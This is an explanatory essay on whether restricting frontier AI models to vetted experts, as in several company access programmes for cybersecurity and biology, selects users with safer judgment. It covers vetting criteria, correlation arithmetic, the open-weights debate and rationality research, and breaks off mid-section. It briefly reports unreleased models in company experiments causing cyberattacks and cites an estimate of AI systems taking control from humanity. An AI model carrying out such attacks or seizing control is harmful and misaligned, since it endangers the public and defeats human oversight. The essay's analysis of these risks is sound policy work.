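# Does Restricting Frontier AI to Experts Select for Safer Judgment?

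## What expert-only access is and what safer judgment would mean

Expert-only access is a rule that lets only vetted professionals or institutions use an AI model, or one of its abilities. To vet applicants, a company checks things such as their identity, employer, purpose and security before giving them access. The rule applies to frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and in 2026 companies used it mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Knowledge in both fields is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm.

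OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses an ordinary request to illustrate the case for checking who users are. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code may want to repair the code or break into it, and the request reads the same either way. Training the model to refuse obstructs the people doing repairs, while training it to answer helps intruders. Expert-only access is an attempt to avoid this choice by considering who is asking.

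Supporters sometimes add that professionals will use a powerful model more safely than the public would. This combines two claims. The first is that vetting selects people with better judgment. The second is that restriction lowers risk for another reason, such as fewer people having the tool or defenders getting it first. A programme could lower risk in the second way without selecting for better judgment, so it helps to know what the companies check.

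### Four programmes and their criteria

OpenAI has two access routes for biologists. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions with a service agreement get models that answer dual-use questions in more detail but still block help with weapons. The other route is access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-science research. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation. OpenAI monitors use, but it does not run the automated monitors that would block a potentially unsafe answer as the model produces it. It describes trusted access as the primary safeguard, so safety depends heavily on who is given access.

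GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology, requires a further review, and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Companies and institutions apply as organisations, while a laboratory at an American university can apply through its principal investigator, the scientist who runs it. OpenAI has also opened the models to selected US government and allied bodies with approved public health and biodefence missions.

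Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI began as a pilot in February 2026, is now called Daybreak. It mostly works by changing how readily a model refuses. According to OpenAI's current help page, any customer whose plan includes GPT-6.2 Astra gets it with standard safeguards, while organisations approved for the upper tier, Daybreak Red, can use the same model with fewer refusals. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red is for businesses, with a few exceptions, and its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. The early participants were mostly large, well-known organisations, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*).

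Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further with Project Glasswing and withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Roughly 50 partners had access in April 2026, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries. A successful attack on the partners' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That risk is a sensible basis for deciding who needs a defensive tool soonest, but it has little to do with how well a partner's staff think.

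Google's period of expert-only access was the briefest. Its Fairwind Program opened on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners, and Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, gave priority to governments and operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. At the end of that month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it first to Fairwind defenders. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these defenders and Google's own teams would also get a version without the usual cyber guardrails. About two weeks later, on 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cybersecurity companies first and then to everyone on 10 November, according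 to Moon (2026) in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Flynn justifies early access as an "adaptation window" that gives defenders time to harden their systems, a justification that does not depend on defenders being wiser than anyone else.

The table lists the published criteria and their conditions. The Fairwind entries come largely from *Fairwind Program*, the page where Google DeepMind sets out its terms.

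| Programme | Identity and employer | Purpose | Security controls | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Business verification and compliance screening for non-government applicants | Legitimate life-science mission and a credible use | Research governance; ability to control access; insider-risk controls | No separate criterion |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Identity and "trust" verification | Authorised defensive work; ability to strengthen cybersecurity | Access only for approved users or projects; extra security set-up for GPT-6 Cyber | Unspecified "risk considerations" |
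| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations whose code many others rely on | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Anthropic's own security requirements | No separate criterion |
| Fairwind, the gate for Argon (Google) | Governments, critical infrastructure, core technology platforms | Defensive and research work only | Phishing-resistant login; internal security teams only; tracking of employee use | Background check on security history and "record of ethical operations" |

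None of these criteria measures judgment. No company says it gives applicants a reasoning test, asks them to estimate a risk, or looks at how an individual has behaved when a rule was inconvenient. Google's check on an organisation's ethical record comes closest. It does examine conduct, but the organisation's rather than the individual's, and a hospital network with a spotless record can still employ a careless analyst. When awarding grants of computing credit, OpenAI looks for teams with a proven history of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. That history is evidence of skill and perhaps of good faith, but OpenAI does not list it as a condition of access.

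The published rules leave the choice of individual users largely to their employers, though the AI companies may check more than they publish. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to restrict the model to authorised people with a legitimate need for it, and to have controls against insiders who misuse their access. Google requires Fairwind partners to record which employees use its models. Any selection for good judgment therefore falls mostly to the personnel department that hires these users or the manager who gives them accounts.

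### Five parts of safer judgment

"Judgment" covers several abilities. A person can be good at one and poor at another, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Rational thinking, as measured by reasoning tasks, is forming beliefs that fit the evidence and making choices that fit one's goals. If a company's servers start crashing after a software update, a rational administrator will check whether the servers without the update have been crashing too. A common threat to rational thinking is myside bias, which is judging evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. A biologist shows myside bias if she repeats an assay when the result disappoints her but accepts it at once when it pleases her, even if she does each step competently.

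Wise reasoning has more to do with perspective. It means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints and weighing competing interests. Suppose a security engineer knows that his patch closes a serious hole in a hospital's scheduling system, but doesn't know what will happen on the wards when the system restarts at noon. If he phones the ward manager before installing it, he is reasoning wisely, and the answer may well be to wait until night.

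Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a technician says she is 95% sure of each of a hundred backups restoring properly, about 95 of them should. If only 80 do, she is overconfident. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Somebody who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how the next one will land. When someone is well calibrated, other people can take the risks they state at face value.

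Safer judgment also involves prudence, the willingness to give up a gain to avoid a serious harm. A postdoctoral researcher finds that the airflow gauge on her safety cabinet reads slightly low. She stops, even though her cells need attention today and she will lose a week's work and possibly miss a conference deadline. A colleague with equally good calibration but less prudence may estimate the danger just as accurately and carry on, because losing the week matters more to him.

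Ethical restraint means not doing harm, or not breaking a protective rule, when one could. A database administrator shows it when he could open a neighbour's medical records without anyone noticing and doesn't. Of these qualities, it is the furthest from cleverness. Rational thinking is defined relative to a person's own goals, whatever they are, so a thief who plans a burglary carefully and weighs the evidence on the guards' habits can score well on it.

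The five parts guard against different kinds of trouble. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* gave preventing misuse by hackers as the reason for holding back Argon, which is a concern about people who lack ethical restraint. But a conscientious scientist who means no harm can still cause an accident through overconfidence, or by continuing when she should stop. Anyone who argues that experts are safer users should say which of the five parts they mean, since evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

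### Intelligence, expertise and credentials

Vetting can select for intelligence, expertise or credentials, which are distinct. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes, and psychologists use "intelligence" to mean whatever explains this pattern across mental ability tests. Expertise is skill and knowledge in a particular field, gained through training and practice. A credential is a sign that a third party can verify, such as a doctorate, a job title or a contract of employment.

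Talent, expertise and credentials usually go together, but not always. A laboratory technician with thirty years of experience may have more practical expertise than anyone else in the lab but no doctorate. A gifted student may not yet have expertise or credentials. A professor may have every relevant credential but have done no lab work since becoming head of the department.

The four programmes rely most on credentials, especially the applicant's employer, understandably, since a company can confirm that from a distance. They sometimes consider expertise too. OpenAI may ask Daybreak applicants about their organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, and Google limits its cyber models to partners' security teams. None of the programmes tests for intelligence, so any selection for it happened years earlier, in university admissions and hiring.

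The argument that vetting yields good judgment needs at least two links. The credential has to indicate ability or expertise, and that ability or expertise has to go with good judgment. How well the credential predicts judgment depends on how strong each link is.

### What selecting on one trait does to another

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures go together. At 1, a person's score on one measure exactly predicts their score on the other, and higher scores on one go with higher scores on the other. At -1, the prediction is also exact, but higher scores on one go with lower scores on the other. At 0, a straight-line prediction from one to the other is no better than guessing the average.

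Statisticians compare measures that have different units by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation is roughly how far scores typically fall from the average. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a person 1 standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people, and a person 2 standard deviations above scores higher than about 98%.

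Now let x be a person's score on ability and y the same person's score on some part of judgment, both in standard deviations. If each follows a normal distribution, and the two are jointly normal (so that a straight line describes the relation between them), then

y = r × x + √(1 − r²) × e

where e stands for everything about judgment that is unrelated to ability. It too has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among people who share a given x, e averages out to zero, and what remains is the rule for selection: people x standard deviations above average on ability are expected to be r × x above average on judgment.

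If the correlation r between ability and judgment is 0.5, people 2 standard deviations above average in ability have an expected judgment 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average. That would put the typical member of the group ahead of about 84% of the public. If r is 0.1, the same selection on ability gives an expected advantage of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 standard deviations, which would put the typical member ahead of about 58%.

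The variation in judgment that ability doesn't predict matters as much as the average. About 12% of these highly able people would still have worse judgment than the average member of the public if r were 0.5, and about 42% would if r were 0.1. A programme that admitted people for their ability would therefore admit many with ordinary or poor judgment, and it couldn't identify them from their ability scores.

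Defenders of vetting could fairly argue that serious harm may come from the worst few users rather than the average one. Suppose that only the bottom 1% of the public on some part of judgment are dangerous. Among people 2 standard deviations above average in ability, an r of 0.5 between ability and that part of judgment would cut the dangerous share from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 16,000. Even an r of 0.1 would cut it to about 1 in 180. A weak correlation that barely moves the average can therefore nearly halve the share of people at the bad extreme. These figures are less reliable than the averages, however, because they depend on the bell curve holding far out in its tail, and there is no particular reason to expect a willingness to steal or sabotage to follow a bell curve.

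If credentials correlate at 0.5 with ability, ability correlates at 0.5 with judgment, and credentials have no other connection with judgment, then the correlation between credentials and judgment is the product, 0.25. People 2 standard deviations above average in credentials would then be, on average, half a standard deviation above average in judgment. If ability correlates with judgment at only 0.1, the product falls to 0.05 and the advantage to 0.1 standard deviations. These numbers are illustrative, and measured correlations differ from one part of judgment to another. Credentials probably do have other connections with judgment. An employer may have dismissed its reckless staff, and long training may teach caution to people who lacked it. Those would be reasons to trust professionals, but they don't support the claim that clever people judge better.

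A last complication affects how to read almost any study of professionals. Among people already chosen for ability, differences in ability predict less. Statisticians call this range restriction. The cause is mechanical: the chosen people differ little in ability, while everything else that shapes their judgment varies about as much as before, so ability accounts for a smaller share of the differences that remain. If u is the spread of ability in the chosen group divided by the spread in the whole population, the correlation within the group becomes

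r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For a group of everyone more than 2 standard deviations above average, u is about 0.34. A correlation of 0.5 in the general population falls to about 0.19 in that group, and a correlation of 0.1 falls to about 0.03.

Once a programme has admitted only very able people, ranking them by ability will do little to predict which of them is likely to cause trouble, so a company that wants to know has to measure something else. But finding hardly any link between ability and judgment among surgeons or virologists does not show that the link is weak in the general population. The surgeons had passed a long series of examinations before anyone studied them, and evaluating expert-only access requires comparing them with people who had not.

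## Three views of what restricting access to experts achieves

Some supporters of expert-only access believe that trained professionals will make better decisions with a powerful model than the public would, so their case depends heavily on a correlation between ability and judgment. Others think the restriction would work even with users of ordinary judgment, as long as there were few of them and the company knew who they were and could cut them off. Critics think the restriction makes things worse, because it gives the strongest tools to people who already have the skill or ambition to misuse them, and does so out of public sight.

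The two kinds of supporter would disagree about what would happen if a company kept its approved organisations, identity checks, activity logs and power to close accounts, but replaced every approved user with a randomly chosen adult. Those who trust expert judgment would expect more accidents and abuse, while those who trust the controls would expect about the same amount of harm, or perhaps less, since most of the new users wouldn't know how to do serious damage.

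### Experts as better judges

Experts know more about what can go wrong. If a model recommends a disinfectant that doesn't work on a particular virus, a virologist will probably notice, while a hobbyist may have no reason to doubt it. The virologist will also have had safety training before working with the virus. She has a career to lose, and her colleagues review risky experiments before she starts them. It seems reasonable to expect her to use the model more safely than a hobbyist would.

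OpenAI comes closest to making this case in explaining its biology programmes. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the intended users as the scientists and organisations "best positioned to advance human health", and lists strong governance and safety oversight among the conditions of access. Two months later, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promised access to government laboratories, academic groups, companies and non-profit organisations with the expertise and governance to use advanced models well. OpenAI treats these users' suitability as following from who they are, and neither document cites evidence that they make fewer mistakes or break fewer rules than other people.

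The most persuasive argument for limiting access to experts is that they can catch a model's wrong answers, which can read as fluently as its right ones. In its work on vaccines and treatments, OpenAI intends to favour projects where expert partners can validate the model's output. But this advantage shrinks as models improve. OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th on generating new sequences. A scientist will struggle to spot the errors of a model that outperforms her just by reading its answers, but she can still test its suggestions in her laboratory, which a hobbyist usually can't.

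People inside the vetted organisations also stress the framework around the user. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, says in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that the value of these models lies partly in the framework a company builds around them. He adds that his company shouldn't trade trust for speed. Cisco is an early participant in the programme and has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair. A large security team can have different people propose, review and install a change, while someone working alone has to do all three.

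Supporters could also point to scientists who have asked for limits on their own field. In early 2026, more than 100 called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that companies use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). This suggests that the signers are prudent, but we can infer little from it about their colleagues who didn't sign.

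But not all of these reasons concern judgment. Knowledge and safety training could improve a scientist's decisions wherever she works. The risk to her career gives her a reason to behave, and a review committee can stop her if she doesn't, even when her judgment is poor. A retired virologist who wants to use GPT-Rosalind at home still has her knowledge and training, but she has no committee and no job to lose. She would be an excellent candidate if judgment mattered most, but OpenAI has no obvious route for her because it takes applications from organisations and from scientists who run university laboratories. Its rules place more weight on the institution than its language about expertise suggests.

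A career can also encourage unsafe behavior. A scientist with a grant to renew has a reason to hurry and, after an accident, a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Control without better judgment

Many supporters of expert-only access defend it without assuming that experts have better judgment than other people. They start from the worry, reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), that more capable models could significantly expand the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. If the danger grows with the number of capable people, a company can reduce it by giving fewer people access. It can also identify its users, which should deter misuse and help investigators afterwards, and it can withdraw access from anyone who causes trouble.

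OpenAI's writing on cybersecurity rests largely on this reasoning. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access should depend on who is using a model and how. OpenAI wants clear, objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks call "know your customer", and plans to automate the process over time. It considers it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Software can confirm that an applicant is a real person who works for a water utility, but it can't determine whether she would phone the hospital ward before restarting the system.

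According to the same document, customers may face limits if they use the most permissive models under "zero data retention", where OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. Customers who reach its models through another company's platform may face similar limits, because OpenAI may know less about who they are and what they are using the models for. A company that relied on its users' good judgment would have less reason to limit those it can't monitor.

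OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the controls in more detail. Users of more permissive models must accept stronger identity checks, legal attestations, security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring. If the risk rises after launch, OpenAI can block more requests, cut a customer's quota, ask users to prove their identity again, move them to a lower tier or remove them. All of these measures would work on a user with poor judgment, and some would be unnecessary if the user had perfect judgment and a secure account.

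OpenAI also refuses some requests from vetted users. In May 2026, approved defenders using GPT-5.5 got fewer refusals when they analysed malware or checked a repair, but OpenAI still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Even the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less. OpenAI says broader access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A company can verify all three without assessing the user's judgment.

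Like Google with Fairwind, Anthropic gives timing as its reason for restricting access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a "head start" for the people who defend important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that partners were to share what they learned with the wider industry. A head start protects the public if the partners find and repair flaws before attackers discover them, which takes skill and enough staff to install the repairs.

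In biology, OpenAI gives both kinds of reason. In its biodefence plan, it asks for expert, well-governed institutions, and in the next paragraph it reserves the ability to "narrow or revoke access". It also hopes to build defences before "less responsible actors" can use similar capabilities, which is a claim about character. When OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to government partners, it again promised security and accountability controls. OpenAI may combine the two because it can see much of what a security analyst does with its model but can't see what a biologist does with the model's answers in a laboratory, so the biologist's institution has to do more of the monitoring.

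Companies may find it hard to keep the number of users small. By April 2026 OpenAI was already extending its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners because, it says, attackers will not wait. It wants to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries such as security firms. Each addition helps a defender who lacked the tool, but also creates one more place where somebody could misuse it. Anthropic began with far fewer partners, so it could rely more on their small number for safety. As a programme grows, its safety depends more on identifying users and removing the bad ones.

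However, OpenAI can't take back what a user learned before it closed their account. Removing access therefore works best against harm that takes many sessions or gives some early warning, and it does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer. It also depends on the person using the account being the person OpenAI approved. Partly for that reason, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection from June 2026.

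OpenAI expects its advantage to be temporary. It says that advanced AI for cybersecurity will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models. If so, restriction delays wider access, and its value depends on how much defenders repair in the meantime.

### Concentrated power and the people it attracts

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early statement of the opposing case. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed licensing the development of the most capable models. Several of his arguments also apply to vetted biologists and security teams, although he wasn't writing about them.

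Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can build one that is incapable of causing harm. To guarantee safety, a company would have to keep the full model to itself and offer everyone else a narrow, supervised service. The people with the full model would then have an enormous advantage over those without it. If AI became powerful enough, rivals and criminals would do whatever they could to get the same access. Wealthy organisations would train their own models, while others would use bribery, blackmail or theft. The most powerful technology would end up with groups that had either great resources or "the moral disregard to steal" it.

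Howard predicts that people who crave power and fail to obtain a model will try to get senior positions at the organisations that have one, or in the government departments that make the decisions, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Expert-only access could have the same selection effect on a smaller scale. Would-be thieves have more reason to seek jobs at a company with special access to a powerful model than at one without it. If enough of them do, approval will make organisations less trustworthy, and a clean record from earlier years won't reveal the change.

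Howard also questions whether ordinary people need controlling at all. He cites work by sociologists on "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster. This work is a useful warning against assuming that professionals are the responsible ones. But supporters of controls can agree with Howard that nearly everyone is decent, because they are mostly worried about the rare person who wants to cause a disaster. How most people behave after an earthquake is little evidence of what that person would do.

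Critics have more reason to worry because vetting for expertise gives a permissive model to people who already know how to use its answers. In a demonstration that OpenAI published, GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a working attack on a test system after the version for most approved users had offered only a defensive check. A professional penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, would know how to use that attack, while an amateur might not. If she turned against her employer, she would have the skill, the tool and a plausible reason for using it. OpenAI itself wants to treat compromised insiders as seriously as outside intruders when it protects its models.

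In 2026, the argument about power shifted from companies to governments. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because suspending it selectively would have been difficult. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel, a senior research fellow at the British defence and security think tank, used the episode to argue that a narrow group was settling questions of access as matters of national security. The order took no account of expertise, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have lost access to models she had helped build, however good her judgment.

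Hurel also criticises an executive order from the same month, which provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The scheme was nominally voluntary, and the threshold for including a model was classified. She contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models for evaluation, but on a published legal basis. Her main questions for any scheme are who sets the tiers, what criteria they publish, and what people can do if they are denied access. She reports that even some of the security researchers with special access don't understand what kind of access they have.

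Such secrecy may also affect how companies behave. Hurel argues that being a government's trusted partner can be commercially valuable, and that a company negotiating alone has little leverage to refuse what officials ask. She calls this risk capture. Countries that lose access, or fear losing it, may turn to models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who has them can run the model without its developer. Hurel notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the open family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If many countries did the same, restriction would move users from services that companies can monitor to models that nobody can monitor.

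Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, including vetting experts. She wants shared, published standards and access limited to the needs and duration of the task. Someone who favours controls could agree to nearly all of that. The dispute is partly about legitimacy, so a perfect safety record among approved users wouldn't settle it. People without approval could still object that they had no say in who was approved.

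Outside scrutiny matters for safety too. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as on public releases. Amos Toh works on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, illustrate his point with examples from that summer, when badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not been released, and the people running the experiments worked for the companies that knew them best.

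These incidents weaken the idea that technical expertise is enough to prevent accidents. They don't show that experts are worse than other people, because nobody gave the same unreleased models to non-experts. They also complicate Howard's argument that governments should regulate how people use models and leave development alone, because a model can't do harm until someone uses it. Testing is a kind of use, so he could say that the principle still holds. But a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that summer's attacks, and the incidents support his other fear, about the small number of people who have the full model.

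### The dispute over open release

Howard instead proposes letting far more people use powerful models, including by releasing their weights. He argues that most people would use them to create and protect, and that a wide range of defenders would spot threats that a few companies would miss. He points to open-source software, which runs most websites, as a field where broad participation has improved security. Governments could still regulate high-risk uses and protect sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories.

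AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, extends this case. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. With an open model, an auditor can look for hidden faults before a hospital relies on it, and the hospital can run it without sending patients' records to the developer. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These figures show a great deal of experimentation but don't measure how much of it made anyone safer. The commentary's central demand is that governments have confident evidence of serious harm before restricting a general-purpose technology.

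The argument about defenders is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. One programmer who finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who installs the update, although OpenAI points out that many organisations run outdated systems or install updates inconsistently. In biology, a defender who identifies a promising vaccine still needs laboratories, trials and factories, and giving more people access to the model would do little to speed up manufacturing.

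The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels explain that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy and share them indefinitely. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards at little cost, or weaken them by accident while adapting it. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and her colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. They propose releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have shown they can manage the risks. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes much of this, including that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model after discovering a dangerous capability.

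But the recall problem is only an argument against publishing weights. Companies can instead sell a model to the general public as a service, keep the weights, monitor use and close the accounts of people who abuse it, as Google chose to do with Gemini 4 Argon after about two weeks of early access for defenders. Anyone who wants to restrict a model to experts therefore has to explain why this wouldn't be enough. The most likely explanation is that monitoring misses too much when there are millions of users, or that the harm would happen too fast for a company to react.

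A 2025 essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, tries to quantify the costs and benefits of open weights. It estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, meaning averaged over all possible outcomes. The calculation starts from COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people, and assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33% or some deadlier pandemics. The essay calls its estimate quite uncertain, and this threefold difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack.

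The essay still concludes that the benefits of releasing such models would probably outweigh these deaths. Its writer puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30%. Open weights might lower that risk by letting researchers outside the companies alter models and study their inner workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The writer nevertheless declines to campaign for release, because the deaths are so much harm to accept for an uncertain gain. A commenter on the essay also doubted the gain, having found little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open models.

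The essay's conclusion depends heavily on that 30%, which many people would dispute. Supporters of vetting could also borrow its argument that the case for open weights would be substantially weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. An access programme for those researchers could supply part of the benefit of open weights without an irreversible release. They would qualify because they had useful work to do, even if their judgment was ordinary.

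### What would settle the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much say the public should have over a technology that affects it, and much of the rest is about facts.

Whether experts judge better depends on how strongly ability and expertise correlate with rational thinking, calibration and ethical restraint. If the correlations are weak, supporters of restricted access would have to rely on experts' training, careers and supervision instead, and an access programme would need to check for these.

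High-containment laboratories offer evidence from practice, because they have long given trained people supervised access to dangerous pathogens. The causes of accidents there are more informative than the accident record alone, which wouldn't prove that experts are careless, since amateurs don't do the same work for comparison. An accident is much better evidence of poor judgment if a scientist skipped a step because she was in a hurry than if a pipe burst. Cases of deliberate misconduct can show whether the insiders responsible had passed the checks meant to stop them, and whether their colleagues had noticed anything wrong.

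AI companies and their critics both need to know who gains the most uplift, the added ability a person gets from using a model. If novices gain the most, keeping the public out removes much of the danger, even if the experts are no wiser. If skilled people gain far more, the few experts a company admits could pose more danger than the many people it excludes, and the restriction would leave the most dangerous users with access.

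## Does intelligence bring rational thinking and wisdom?

Intelligent people do clearly better on reasoning problems that have a right answer. But they seem about as likely as anyone else to favour evidence for what they already believe, and they score only slightly higher on psychologists' measures of wisdom. A company that selected for intelligence would therefore get some parts of safer judgment but not others.

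### Being able to reason well and being inclined to

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of rational thinking. They measure how well people reason when they know they have to. In daily life, people must notice for themselves that a question is harder than it looks, so even those who can reason well may not do so. Stanovich therefore distinguishes the ability to reason well from the inclination to do so, which psychologists call a thinking disposition.

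A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05, for a total of $1.10. Most adults can do this sum, but those who answer 10 cents usually haven't checked their answer, because it felt right.

A security engineer can make a similar mistake with a patch. She knows she should test it on a spare server first, and would say so on an exam. But the patch looks simple, so she installs it without testing it.

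In practice, it is hard to tell the ability to reason well from the inclination to do so. In the bat-and-ball problem, some people see at once that the ball costs 5 cents. They tend to be more intelligent, perhaps because practice has made this kind of reasoning automatic. Someone who gets the problem right may therefore be careful, quick with numbers, or both.

### Problems with a right answer

*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta and its technical university, Georgia Tech. About half had some college education. The researchers measured intelligence with pattern puzzles, number series, memory tasks and tests of attention control, which is the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. In one attention test, an asterisk flashed on one side of a screen, and participants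 had to look at the other side to see a letter before it disappeared.

They measured rational thinking with three kinds of problem. In one, participants read a description of somebody drawn at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men. The description sounded like a man, but the person was still more likely to be a woman. In another, they read about a woman who sounded like a feminist activist and decided whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely than the first. In the third, they had to choose the two cards that could show a rule to be false. Participants found this very difficult, scoring an average of 0.74 out of 10.

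The researchers then estimated what the intelligence tests had in common and what the rationality tests had in common, which removes much of the error in any single test. These two latent factors had a correlation of 0.54, so intelligence accounted for about 29% of the variation in rational thinking (0.54 squared). That is a lot for one trait, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Attention control accounted for part of the link, as one would expect if solving these problems means resisting a tempting answer.

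The figure of 0.54 is probably too high for predicting how someone will do on a particular problem. The nine correlations between the three rationality tests and the three tests of solving new problems range from 0.07 to 0.40 and average about 0.25. Burgoyne and colleagues also left out a fourth rationality task, in which participants estimated, for example, how likely a patient was to have skin cancer after a positive test, given how rare the disease was. They left it out because people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the correct one. They acknowledge that this result could be evidence against a single underlying ability to think rationally.

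One study found a much closer link between intelligence and rationality. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh analysed data on 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. They had taken tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, as well as the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that includes the bat and ball. Bates found that a single factor explained performance on all the tests, and that adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the explanation. He calls the reflection test "a great little IQ test". He also compared identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half, and concluded that much of the overlap was genetic.

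If Bates is right, a company that chose intelligent users would also get people who resist tempting wrong answers. But his measure of rationality had only a few questions, and people who are good with numbers have an advantage on problems like the bat and ball, regardless of how reflective they are. The problems that Burgoyne and colleagues used need less arithmetic, which may be one reason they found a weaker link between intelligence and rationality. Neither study measured how people treat evidence for claims they would like to be true.

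### Evidence people want to believe

Stanovich and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on that question in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). In one of their group's experiments, American participants read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% said the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% said Germany should ban it. This difference shows a large myside bias, and participants above the median in intelligence showed it as much as those below.

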